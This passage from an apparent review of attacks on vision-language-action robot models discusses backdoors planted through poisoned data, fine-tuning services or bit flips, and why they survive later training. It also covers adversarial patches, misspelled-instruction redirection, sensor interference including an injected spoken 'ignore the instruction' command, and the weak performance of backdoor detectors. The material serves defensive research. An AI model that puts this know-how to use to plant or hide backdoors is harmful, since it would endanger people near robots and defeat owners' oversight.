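| Test | Clean model, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, with trigger | ASR |
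|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA on LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA on SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT on a real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

The LIBERO results are the most convincing, because the robot completed nearly every task without the trigger. The real-arm result is weaker despite an ASR of 79.8%, because that robot failed about 70% of its tasks even without the trigger, and the trigger lowered its success rate by only 23 percentage points. In SimplerEnv, the clean model succeeded less than 30% of the time on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, putting an eggplant in a basket, the trigger cut the backdoored model's success rate from 96% to zero.

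The tests don't establish the paper's claim that INFUSE survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning by the user. In the LIBERO experiments, the attacker planted the backdoor using 90 other tasks from the same benchmark, so the user's scenes resembled the attacker's. The SpatialVLA test is better evidence of generality, because the user's fine-tuning data came from a different collection, recorded on real robots.

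In a further experiment, the researchers planted the backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA, applied the same clean fine-tuning each time, and found that the backdoor's location matters.

| Where the attacker planted the backdoor | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable modules only | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Modules that fine-tuning changes most | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

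In the bottom row, the backdoor has almost disappeared, and even the ASR of 10.8% overstates its remaining effect. On LIBERO-Object, that model did slightly better with the trigger than without it. The formula still gives an ASR of 15.3% because the model had become worse at its tasks in general.

The middle row is more surprising, because planting a backdoor in the whole model also changes the stable modules. Presumably, training placed part of that backdoor in the action head, where the user's fine-tuning overwrote it, leaving only a fragment in the stable modules.

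### Outsourced fine-tuning

A dishonest fine-tuning service is the last to train the model, so the backdoored model may never get clean training unless the customer later adapts it to new tasks. Two papers report conflicting results on how such later training affects BadVLA, an attack that makes the perception module represent a scene very differently when the trigger is present.

In the first test, *BadVLA* took a model with a backdoor for one LIBERO suite and fine-tuned it again for each of the other three. The model could not complete any task in those suites beforehand, so it had a lot to learn. Afterwards, the average ASR on the three new suites was between 87.5% and 97.7%, depending on the starting suite. Including the starting suite, where the model kept its original score, the averages range from 90.6% to 97.9%.

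The individual scores understate the backdoor's effect. The lowest, 71.2%, belongs to a model that completed 70.0% of its tasks without the trigger, while a clean model completed 98.3%. Since $70.0/98.3 \approx 0.712$, the formula produces that score only if the model completed no tasks with the trigger. All twelve scores are consistent with no tasks being completed with the trigger. As far as these scores show, the second round of fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor at all.

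*Inject Once Survive Later* got a very different result. After clean fine-tuning, BadVLA's ASR on OpenVLA averaged only 31.7% over the same four suites. It was 45.2% on π0.5, 39.4% on SpatialVLA and 36.6% on the real arm. (The simulation average of 38.8% mentioned earlier covers the first three models.)

| | *BadVLA*'s own test | Retest in *Inject Once Survive Later* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the backdoor started | A model fine-tuned for one suite | A base model trained on 90 other LIBERO tasks |
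| Clean training afterwards | For a different suite | For each of the four suites |
| Success without trigger | 70% to 100% | 75.5% to 95.5% |
| Success with trigger | 0%, by the formula | 54.0% to 67.8% |

Both papers use the same formula for attack success rate, so the scoring does not explain the difference. A faulty reproduction of BadVLA probably doesn't either, because the retest found that the success rate dropped sharply after fine-tuning, so the reproduced attack must have worked before then.

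A more likely explanation is that the two rounds of clean training could update different parts of the model. If the perception module stayed frozen during BadVLA's clean fine-tuning, as it does in the attack's second stage, the shift in features could not have faded. *Inject Once Survive Later* makes the related objection that BadVLA relies on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. An attacker has no such influence when someone downloads a model and trains it privately, so the retest is probably the better guide to that case. *BadVLA*'s own result may be the better guide for users who keep the encoder and projector frozen.

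This explanation is incomplete. In OpenVLA, BadVLA changes the projector, one of the modules that *Inject Once Survive Later* found to be stable, so by the reasoning behind INFUSE, the backdoor should have survived.

The later modules may explain the difference. BadVLA does not train the backbone to produce particular actions from the shifted features. It relies on the backbone failing when it receives them, so further training could happen to make the backbone more tolerant of them. INFUSE trains the backbone to respond to the trigger with chosen actions. If this explanation is right, a stable location would help a backdoor last but would not be enough by itself. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same BadVLA model twice, once with the projector frozen and once with it free to change.

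Even in the retest, fine-tuning did not make the robot safe. OpenVLA completed an average of 87.1% of its tasks across the four suites without the trigger and 62.2% with it. In one suite, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 89.8% to 20.4% when the trigger appeared. A customer who relied on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor could still have a robot that fails far more often when a certain object is on the table.

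*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tests a targeted backdoor, again planted by an attacker who controls the fine-tuning. The researchers trained the backdoored OpenVLA-OFT model further on clean data and ran 500 attempts with the trigger and 500 without it in each condition.

| Clean training afterwards | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Normal task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
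| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

The backdoor weakened slowly. The difference between 1,000 and 5,000 steps is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers attribute part of the overall decline to the robot generally getting worse at handling objects. Removing the backdoor this way would probably take much more training, and normal performance was already falling. But the test covers only one model and one suite, and fine-tuning for a new robot might change the model more.

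### Changing the stored parameters

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training, by changing the model's stored parameters directly. In *FlipVLA* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues did this to OpenVLA-OFT and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 by flipping fewer than 100 bits. The attack success rate in simulation was between 90.22% and 100%, and task success without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a way to alter its parameters, which is much harder than uploading a poisoned dataset. But screening the training data cannot catch this attack, because the data is clean.

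### Why early corruption can last

All the modules act together when the robot runs, but fine-tuning changes some far more than others. It can substantially change the action decoder while leaving the encoder almost as the publisher released it. A user who sees the robot learn new movements may therefore conclude that the whole model has changed, even though the modules that recognise the trigger are nearly the same.

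Many developers deliberately increase this difference. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) reports that many VLAs, including SmolVLA, keep the vision encoder frozen during training. The paper uses a VLA whose original training updated the encoder, but freezes the encoder and most of the language backbone when fine-tuning the model for its own robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, describes a growing trend of preventing the action decoder's training from changing the backbone at all.

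Freezing the backbone protects knowledge it gained from a huge amount of web data, which fine-tuning on a few hours of demonstrations could damage. But freezing a module also preserves any backdoor in it. If a base model's encoder responds to a red mug in a way the attacker intended, the frozen encoder will respond in exactly the same way after fine-tuning. The later modules could still learn to ignore that response, but the loss won't train them to if the mug never appears in the user's demonstrations.

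Even when no weights are frozen, VLAs may retain what they learned early. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained VLAs forget surprisingly little when they learn tasks one after another. The paper studies ordinary tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about backdoors. Still, a method that helps a robot retain ordinary skills, such as opening a drawer, could also help it retain its response to a trigger.

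Users cannot reliably detect a backdoor by looking for modules that fine-tuning left unchanged. *Inject Once Survive Later* suggests detecting "unusually static modules" as a possible defence, but its measurements show that the encoder and backbone are static in clean models too. When the researchers reset a fifth of the modules in a backdoored model, the attack success rate was still 90.4%.

### Have there been real incidents?

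None of the studies cited here describes a real case of someone planting a backdoor in a robot dataset or a published VLA. The researchers carried out all of the attacks on their own models and robots. Real backdoors could still have gone unnoticed, because the owner of a backdoored robot might never see the trigger, or might blame a single dropped cup on ordinary error.

The closest real-world example that Bühler and Schutera give involves a chatbot rather than a robot. They cite a social media post about xAI's Grok as a demonstration that malicious text spread across the internet can compromise a model's behaviour.

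Attackers may also find easier targets than the model. A June 2026 survey of robot security by Gong, Chen and colleagues (also titled *SoK*, but separate from the sensor study mentioned earlier) distinguishes a backdoored model like BadVLA's from a tampered copy of SROS2, a set of security tools for robot software. Tampering with SROS2 compromises the software around the model, so a robot can be unsafe even if every stage of the VLA's training was clean.

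## What risks does coupling create without any poisoned data?

An attacker can make a VLA trained on clean data fail by changing what the robot sees or hears while it works. Like a backdoor trigger, the changed input affects the motors through the network's features, but these run-time attacks exploit weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind.

Coupling makes such weaknesses easier to find. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate gradients with respect to the camera image instead of the parameters, which shows how each pixel affects the robot's movement. In a modular pipeline, a hand-written planner between the camera and the motors would often block these gradients.

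### Printed patches

Wang, Han and colleagues used this calculation to design small, colourful patches that disrupt OpenVLA (*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 2024; presented at ICCV 2025). Their most effective patch pushes each targeted number toward whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value, because a shift into a neighbouring action bin would barely move the arm off course. If the arm should move 1 cm to the right and can move at most 2 cm either way, the patch pushes it toward 2 cm left.

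Across the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA failed an average of 23.5% of its tasks without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and 100% with the best optimised patch. In 100 trials on a physical arm, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time, and the arm moved erratically in the successful attacks.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports a clearer physical result. A robot arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one.

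### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

An attacker needs the model's parameters to design a patch this way, and a company may keep them secret. But many developers start from a public base model, so an attacker can design the patch on the public version and hope it transfers to the private one. If patches transfer well, keeping the parameters secret gives the company little protection.

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using one OpenVLA model and tested it on 11 other models. The patch weakens the features that represent the robot's real arm and produces arm-like features of its own. The table gives average failure rates for each family of models. The "earlier patch" uses the method that transferred best among those of Wang, Han and colleagues.

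| Models tested | No patch | Earlier patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other OpenVLA models | 28.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| Four UniVLA models | 5.1% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| Four CronusVLA models | 8.3% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The overall average for VLA-Hijack, 61.6%, hides large differences. The patch disabled OpenVLA's close relatives almost completely but had little effect on CronusVLA.

The lead over earlier patches may also be exaggerated. Wang, Han and colleagues reported that a patch designed on real-world images made OpenVLA fail every LIBERO task. When Fu and colleagues re-created this test, the failure rates were 28.4% to 49.4%, not far above the 16.0% to 45.2% without a patch. It is unclear why the two teams' results differ.

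Fu and colleagues argue that earlier patches transfer poorly because they exploit how one model encodes its actions, which varies between designs. But every VLA that relies on a camera to guide its movements must locate its own arm in the image. Even an ordinary picture of a robot arm raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate from 16.0% to 66.2%.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, by contrast, see a patch's resemblance to a robot arm as a sign that it is tied to one robot and setting. Their own patch looks abstract, yet it cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model they had not used to design it from 98.25% to 5.75%. Wang, Xu and Li offer a way to reconcile the two views. They found that this abstract patch also produces robot-like features inside the model. When they forced another patch to leave the real arm's features unchanged, it did little more harm than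 random noise.

Lu, Yu and colleagues also explain transfer mathematically. They assume that a linear map approximately converts one model's visual features into another's. If a patch shifts the features of the public model by $\Delta_{\text{public}}$, the shift in the private model satisfies

$$\lVert\Delta_{\text{private}}\rVert \ \ge\ \sigma\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{public}}\rVert - \varepsilon,$$

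where $\sigma$ is the least the map stretches any direction and $\varepsilon$ limits the part of the shift that the map misses. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (invented values), a shift of 10 in the public model guarantees a shift of at least 4 in the private one. In their test, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the second model's features. This makes transfer plausible, but the guarantee is empty if $\sigma$ is close to zero, and a shift in the features doesn't always cause a harmful movement.

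Some models resist these patches even when the attacker has a copy of the model. Wang, Xu and Li used the method of Lu, Yu and colleagues to design a patch for π0 on LIBERO-Spatial. The patch cut π0's success rate on that suite from 95% to 53%, but π0 still succeeded in 97% of attempts on LIBERO-Object.

### Misspelled instructions

The instruction also has a direct path to the motors. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues searched for small spelling changes that send the robot to a different goal. In one example, changing "put the bowl on the stove" to "put the bowl on the staove" makes the robot put the bowl on the plate, although the altered instruction never mentions a plate.

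An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task and failed the original one. Across nine VLAs, the attack success rate ranged from 82.8% to 97.5%, usually after changing only two to five characters in the instruction. The success rate on the original task also collapsed when a physical arm was given the altered instructions.

To find out how the misspelling works, the researchers replaced the activations for the misspelled word in π0.5 with those for the correct word. The robot's first movements then stopped resembling the attacker's task. Doing the same for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The error therefore starts in the representation of one word and reaches the arm because nothing in between checks the movement against the instruction.

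These success rates are for an attacker who can try different wordings on the same model in the same scene until one works. They also cover only episodes in which the model could complete both tasks when asked plainly. For OpenVLA, that was at most 69.4% of episodes, so the attacker could redirect no more than about 64% of all episodes.

The most effective defence was to replace each instruction with the closest match from a list of approved commands. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, this cut the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 7.4% and preserved 94.2% of normal performance. It also gives engineers a readable interface they can check, but it sacrifices some of the free-form language that makes VLAs attractive.

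### Interference with sensors

An attacker can also interfere with the sensors without knowing anything about the model. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested eight such attacks on four VLAs. Six used lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound to corrupt the camera image, and two injected sound into the microphone. The paper simulated the attacks in LIBERO, then carried them out on a physical Franka arm, with ten attempts for each combination of model and attack.

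Without interference, the four models together completed 33 of 40 attempts at moving a block. Under the six camera attacks, they completed 12 of 240, and π0 accounted for 11 of those. The robots dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically.

Lu, Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulations matched the physical results well, but some of the results differed. In simulation, π0 completed 91% of its tasks under the strongest projected light, whereas the physical arm succeeded in one of ten attempts. The researchers had fine-tuned the physical robot's models on only an hour of recordings, which may have made the models more fragile.

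Blinding the camera would also stop a modular robot from doing its job, but its planner might halt the arm. The VLAs in this study kept producing movements from the corrupted images. The study does not show how much safer a modular robot would be, because it did not test one.

The microphone attacks show how language and vision interact. When noise blocked the instruction, π0 completed only 4.6% of the tasks in LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks are possible in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of the tasks in LIBERO-Object, where a model can infer the task from the scene.

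The other microphone attack added a spoken command to ignore the instruction and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT then completed 7% of its tasks in one suite and none in the other three, while the original OpenVLA completed between 28% and 78%. Lu, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a component of OpenVLA-OFT that lets the instruction modify the visual features, which makes the robot better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

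### Failure or chosen behaviour?

*AttackVLA* compared run-time attacks on three models under one protocol. The results below are for four of these attacks, averaged over the LIBERO suites. The two patch attacks use methods from Wang, Han and colleagues, and their score is the share of tasks the robot failed. For the other two attacks, the score is the share of attempts in which the arm stayed still throughout.

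| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that maximises the movement error | 100% | 39.5% | Not applicable |
| Patch that forces chosen action values | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| Altered camera image (FreezeVLA) | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| Altered instruction (RoboGCG) | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% |

The patches may be even weaker than they appear in the table, because their scores include tasks the robot would have failed anyway. In the same study, SpatialVLA models with the BackdoorVLA backdoor failed 39% of tasks without the trigger, and π0-FAST models failed 24.5%. These rates are almost the same as the 39.5% and 24.8% in the table, so those two patches may have had no effect. On a physical arm, a printed patch led to failure in 42.5% of 200 attempts, but backdoored models on that arm failed 40% of the time without their trigger. A clean model might fail less often than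 a backdoored one, so the comparison is approximate.

FreezeVLA is more convincing because an arm that is working normally rarely stays still for a whole task. It is also the only attack in the table that remained effective on all three models.

In November 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that existing run-time attacks mostly made the robot fail or freeze, and that none could steer it through a complete task of the attacker's choice. Seven months later, the misspelling attack steered a robot through such a task.

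### How run-time attacks differ from backdoors

Run-time attackers need access to the robot's surroundings, instructions or sensors, but they don't have to tamper with the model or its training as backdoor attackers do. They usually also need the target model or a similar one to prepare the attack, although sensor interference requires neither. A backdoor attacker may not need to be near the robot, because someone else could accidentally put the trigger on the table.

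A run-time attack ends when someone removes the patch or turns off the laser, whereas a backdoor stays in the model. The weakness that the attack exploits can also persist, since the same patch disabled OpenVLA models fine-tuned for different tasks. But an owner who knows about the weakness can train against it. When Lu, Chen and colleagues added simulated sensor attacks to OpenVLA's training data, the model's success rate under medium ultrasound blur rose from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the suite. To train against a backdoor in the same way, the owner would need to know the trigger.

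Backdoors also give an attacker more precise control than the misspelling attack, which could only redirect the robot to a task it already performed on request. The attacker also had to search for a wording that worked in that scene. A backdoor attacker can teach the model a new response, such as opening the gripper halfway through a task, without training it in every scene where the trigger might appear.

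A defender can look for run-time attacks in the robot's inputs. Wang, Xu and Li use the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image and compare that with where the model's visual features place it. In their duck test, this check detected the patch in all 20 attempts, and masking the suspicious parts of the image let the robot complete 16 of them. The check misses attacks that change the model's visual features for the target object but not for the arm.

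Ordinary things can also disrupt a VLA, so looking for strange patterns is not enough. When Wang, Xu and Li added a second robot arm to the scene, OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%. Two robots working side by side might cause the same failure without an attacker.

A defender may be able to inspect the training data and the model's parameters for a backdoor before the robot is switched on.

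## Why does black-box deployment weaken conventional defences?

Most conventional backdoor defences come from research on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Some need the training data, the model's parameters or a clean copy of the model, and a customer who uses a VLA over a network has none of these. These defences do poorly even when researchers supply everything they need, because a VLA outputs a changing stream of movements instead of a label, and a triggered movement may be normal in itself.

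### Three meanings of "black box"

Security papers apply "black box" to an attacker, a user or a model, and these three uses are easy to confuse.

Chen and colleagues use "black-box" to describe an attacker's access. They call data poisoning a black-box setting because the attacker supplies demonstrations but cannot see or change the model. *State Backdoor* similarly sorts run-time attacks by whether the attacker can calculate the model's gradients. An attacker with full access is "white-box".

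In black-box deployment, the user cannot inspect the model's internals and sees only inputs and actions. *BadVLA* claims that its backdoor works "even under black-box deployment", although its attacker is white-box. These descriptions are compatible because the attacker can be a dishonest training service with full access to a model that its customer cannot inspect.

"Black box" can also describe a model whose parameters are available but which nobody can interpret. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a user who downloads a VLA and runs it on their own computer. This user can record every activation but has no poisoned data, no examples of the trigger and no way to audit how others trained the model. The activations are unlabelled numbers, so the user cannot read from them a rule such as "drop the cup when a red mug appears".

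When a company publishes a model's parameters, users are no longer limited to black-box access. But publication doesn't make the model easier to interpret, and it gives attackers a copy to study.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | The demonstrations, including those behind the base model | The developer; users only if the data is public or their own |
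| Pruning or repairing weights | The parameters, clean demonstrations and, for some methods, a clean earlier copy | Users of a downloaded model, if a clean copy exists |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The parameters, clean images and a guess at the wrong output | Users of a downloaded model, except for the guess |
| Comparing internal activations (DeDe, DUP-MS) | Activations during use, and clean examples | Users of a downloaded model |
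| Perturbing inputs (STRIP, TeCo) | Many extra predictions for each image, ideally with probabilities | Any user in principle, but an online service may return only actions |
| Cleaning images | Control of the image before it reaches the model | Any user |
| Testing on clean tasks | A robot or a simulator | Any user |

A customer of an online service can clean images, run ordinary tests and perhaps perturb inputs. Someone who downloads the model can try almost every defence except screening data that the developer has kept private.

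### Screening data and repairing weights

Defenders screen training data for examples that do not fit with the rest. One classic method, activation clustering, groups images with the same label according to the activations they produce. If the "stop sign" images form one large group and one small, tight group, the small group may be poisoned.

Robot demonstrations have no such labels, and they vary widely even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, one person may lift a cup from the left and another from above. Chen and colleagues adapted activation clustering to VLAs and found that this ordinary variation caused many false alarms.

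General outlier detectors do not solve the problem either. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) found that a standard detector caught older attacks 96% to 98% of the time but newer, less conspicuous ones only 1% to 18% of the time.

Screening also depends on who holds the data. Anyone can inspect the community datasets behind SmolVLA, but a customer who sends 200 demonstrations to a fine-tuning service can check only those 200. Those demonstrations may be entirely clean, as with BadVLA and FlipVLA.

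A user who has the parameters can look for the backdoor there instead. Weight auditing compares each module with the same module in a clean earlier copy, then resets the modules that differ most. This requires an earlier copy the user trusts, such as the public OpenVLA if they paid a service to fine-tune it. A user who downloaded a base model with a backdoor already in it may not have one.

Fu, Guo and colleagues tested weight auditing on OpenVLA by resetting the 20% of modules that differed most. They ran 500 rollouts per suite both with and without the trigger. They define attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall in the defended model's success when the trigger appears, and *SilentDrift* uses the same formula. Auditing had almost no effect against BadVLA, and ASR averaged 99.9% across the four LIBERO suites. Against INFUSE, which hides its backdoor in modules that fine-tuning barely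 changes, ASR averaged 60.1% but varied greatly between suites.

| Suite (INFUSE, after auditing) | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 77.2% | 20.9% |
| Object | 98.0% | 61.4% | 37.3% |
| Goal | 92.6% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| Long tasks | 89.2% | 15.0% | 83.2% |

A user could not rely on this repair even where it worked. The first column shows that the Spatial and Goal models both perform well without the trigger. Only a test with the trigger reveals that auditing removed most of the backdoor from one model and almost none from the other.

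It is unclear why auditing did better against INFUSE. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the action decoder most, so an audit that ranks modules by change may reset harmless ones and miss those that hold the backdoor. INFUSE's training may have changed the encoder and backbone enough to put some of their modules among the 20% that changed most. But in INFUSE's original evaluation, the backdoor largely survived resetting a fifth of the modules, so the audit's partial success may depend on the set-up.

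Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that normal tasks do not need. Fine-Pruning, a well-known version, then trains the model on clean data to repair the damage. When Fu, Guo and colleagues applied it to INFUSE models, the robot completed none of 500 LIBERO-Spatial attempts without the trigger. On LIBERO-Object, it completed 77 of 179 attempts without the trigger and none of 149 with it. Fine-Pruning had damaged the robot's normal ability without restoring its behaviour around the trigger. Some runs were incomplete, but the loss of normal ability is too large to be chance.

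Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem. One version of their attack deliberately stores the backdoor in rarely active neurons, which should make it an easy target for pruning. Yet pruning lowered its targeted ASR only from 94.5% to 73.4%. The two results may reflect different amounts of pruning. A light prune can leave the backdoor working, while a heavy one can remove neurons the robot needs for a precise grasp. (Fine-tuning on clean data, another kind of repair, weakens some backdoors and barely affects others.)

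### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has a backdoored classifier can try to work out what its trigger looks like. For each label $y$, the defender searches for a small patch that makes the classifier give that label to every clean image:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i \oplus_m p),\ y\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

Here $x_i \oplus_m p$ is a clean image with the pattern $p$ pasted over the region $m$, and $\ell$ is small when the classifier $f$ outputs $y$. The last term penalises large patches. If nine of a classifier's ten labels need a patch that covers a quarter of the image and the tenth needs only a tiny one, the tenth label probably has a backdoor, and the small patch resembles its trigger.

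The method needs a list of wrong answers to try. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but OpenVLA has $256^7$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, possible actions at every step. A defender might find a backdoor like DropVLA's by trying only a few dangerous commands, such as opening the gripper, but an untargeted backdoor has no particular wrong action to search for.

If the defender instead looks for any small patch that makes the robot fail, finding one does not show that anyone has tampered with the model, because such patches also exist for models with no backdoor. The printed patches of Wang, Han and colleagues made clean OpenVLA models fail every LIBERO task.

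Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested two reconstruction methods on real robots under conditions that should have suited the methods. The attacker had poisoned 30% of the training data so that a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera view made the robot perform a chosen dangerous movement, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table. There was therefore a definite wrong output to find. ASR here is the share of triggered attempts that led to the dangerous movement.

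Across four tasks, with 30 attempts each, the attack success rate (ASR) on OpenVLA was 93.3% without a defence and 75.0% with UNICORN, which tries to cover many types of trigger with one search. BTI-DBF separates out the features the model needs for normal inputs, reconstructs a trigger from the rest and uses it to retrain the model. BTI-DBF lowered the ASR to 61.7%, but the model's success rate without the trigger also fell, from 82.5% to 75.0%.

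### Perturbing the input

STRIP, a detector from 2019, relies on a backdoored classifier being stubborn. It blends the suspect image with a series of other pictures and records how much the predictions vary. A clean image of a stop sign loses its identity when blended with a dog or a tree, so the classifier becomes uncertain. If a trigger forces the answer "speed limit", the classifier may keep giving it whatever else is in the picture. STRIP measures the uncertainty with entropy,

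$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. A prediction split evenly among four labels has an entropy of about 1.39. One that gives 99% to "speed limit" and 1% to another label has an entropy of about 0.06, and STRIP flags images whose average is that low.

TeCo damages the image in several ways, such as blurring it or adding noise, and increases the severity until the predicted label changes. A clean image's label tends to change at about the same severity for each kind of damage, but a triggered image's label may change as soon as blur spoils the trigger and yet stay the same under much more severe damage of another kind.

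Both methods look for a fixed label that a trigger imposes. BadVLA imposes none, since its trigger makes the arm wander off course. DropVLA fixes one of the seven numbers, but only while the gripper should be holding something. A clean VLA can also output the same action for many slightly different images. When the arm is crossing empty space, for example, "keep moving forward" may be right for all of them.

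It is also unclear what should count as a changed label. If each of OpenVLA's bins covers 0.16 mm of movement, as in the earlier example, slight noise can change the chosen bin without visibly affecting the arm. An engineer has to decide how large a difference matters, and the threshold is different for reaching across a table and inserting a peg. π0 adds a further difficulty because it outputs continuous movements and does not assign probabilities to a list of actions.

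Repeated predictions take time as well. In simulations by Fu, Guo and colleagues, one query to OpenVLA took about 0.1 seconds. Checking 20 altered copies of each image one after another would therefore take about two seconds, during which the arm either waits or moves unchecked. Running the copies in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware.

### How the older detectors performed on VLAs

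*TMT* (2026) compared its new detector with STRIP, TeCo and two detectors that use the model's internal representations, DeDe and DUP-MS. DeDe trains a decoder to rebuild the camera image from the encoder's embedding and a partly masked copy of the image. If a trigger has distorted the embedding, the rebuilt image should match the original poorly. DUP-MS, originally designed for language models, measures how far the activations are from those of clean examples and how they change from layer to layer.

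All four detectors were adapted to OpenVLA-OFT models that each had one of three backdoors. BadVLA makes the robot fail, GoBA sends it to a "toxic" box, and DropVLA opens the gripper. The detectors learned to recognise normal behaviour from clean rollouts, either of three long LIBERO tasks or of every task in the test. In the first case, the test used the other seven tasks. Each cell gives the share of triggered rollouts that set off an alarm, then the share of clean rollouts that did.

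| Detector | Clean rollouts it learned from | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Other tasks | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| STRIP | All tasks | 30.0% / 3.0% | 80.4% / 3.0% | 22.5% / 3.8% |
| TeCo | Other tasks | 0.6% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 6.0% / 1.6% |
| TeCo | All tasks | 14.6% / 64.0% | 68.0% / 49.8% | 63.1% / 41.3% |
| DeDe | Other tasks | 0.6% / 3.4% | 2.0% / 6.9% | 0% / 0% |
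| DeDe | All tasks | 83.4% / 4.4% | 66.8% / 5.0% | 36.9% / 3.8% |
| DUP-MS | Other tasks | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% |
| DUP-MS | All tasks | 0% / 63.8% | 99.2% / 62.8% | 69.4% / 61.9% |

On tasks new to the detectors, every detector caught less than a quarter of the triggered rollouts for every attack. Several were more likely to stop the robot in a clean rollout than in a triggered one.

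In some cases, the detectors worked much better on familiar tasks. STRIP caught 80.4% of GoBA rollouts and DeDe caught 83.4% of BadVLA rollouts, both with few false alarms, so the old detectors can work on VLAs. But each worked well against only some of the attacks, and an owner doesn't know which attack to expect. They also needed clean examples of every task, whereas people buy a VLA partly because it can follow new instructions.

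Setting the alarm threshold is much of the difficulty in detecting backdoors on unfamiliar tasks. For GoBA, STRIP scored a triggered rollout as more suspicious than a clean one in 94% of random pairs (an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 0.94). But it caught only 4% of triggered rollouts, because the threshold that suited three tasks was far too high for the other seven. A defender with examples of the trigger could adjust the threshold, but would then have little need for a detector.

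Against BadVLA on unfamiliar tasks, DUP-MS had an AUC of 0.001, meaning it scored triggered rollouts as more normal than clean ones almost every time. Reversing the score would catch BadVLA but fail on GoBA, where the AUC was 0.841 in the expected direction.

Results on other models were mixed. DUP-MS caught 62.3% of GoBA rollouts on π0.5 and 67.0% on the smaller VLA-Adapter, with false alarms in 13.0% and 6.3% of clean rollouts. DeDe caught almost none on either. On a physical arm running π0.5, DUP-MS detected every GoBA rollout but raised an alarm in two-thirds of the clean ones, while DeDe detected nothing. STRIP and TeCo were excluded from that test because they were too slow for the arm.

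A weakness of these comparisons is that the team that adapted the old detectors was also promoting a new one, and a better adaptation might perform better. But the pattern is plausible, especially for GoBA. A robot that has switched to the attacker's goal still approaches an object, closes its gripper, lifts and lets go. These movements are all normal for the model, but the choice of object is wrong. A detector that compares movements only with normal ones, and not with the instruction, has little evidence of the attack.

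Fu, Guo and colleagues point out that watching only the robot's actions may also raise the alarm too late. BadVLA's triggered arm starts out moving normally, so by the time its path looks wrong, the gripper may already have missed the cup or knocked it over.

### Cleaning the camera image

Image cleaning needs no access to the model and no list of labels. A user can compress each camera image or add noise to it before the VLA receives it. Either treatment is meant to destroy the fine detail that some triggers depend on, without trying to detect them, while leaving objects such as cups and bowls recognisable.

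*BadVLA* tested JPEG compression and added noise as defences against its own attack. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the attack success rate was 98.8% with neither defence, 97.7% under the strongest compression, and 94.1% under the strongest noise.

Cleaning the images did not weaken the backdoor, despite the small decline in ASR. The ASR in *BadVLA* also falls if a treatment makes the robot worse at its normal job. On LIBERO-Object, the strongest noise lowered success without the trigger to 86.7%, compared with 98.3% for a model with no backdoor. Since $86.7/98.3 \approx 0.882$, which matches the published ASR of 88.2%, the robot must still have completed no tasks with the trigger present. The same is true of the other three suites and of the strongest compression.

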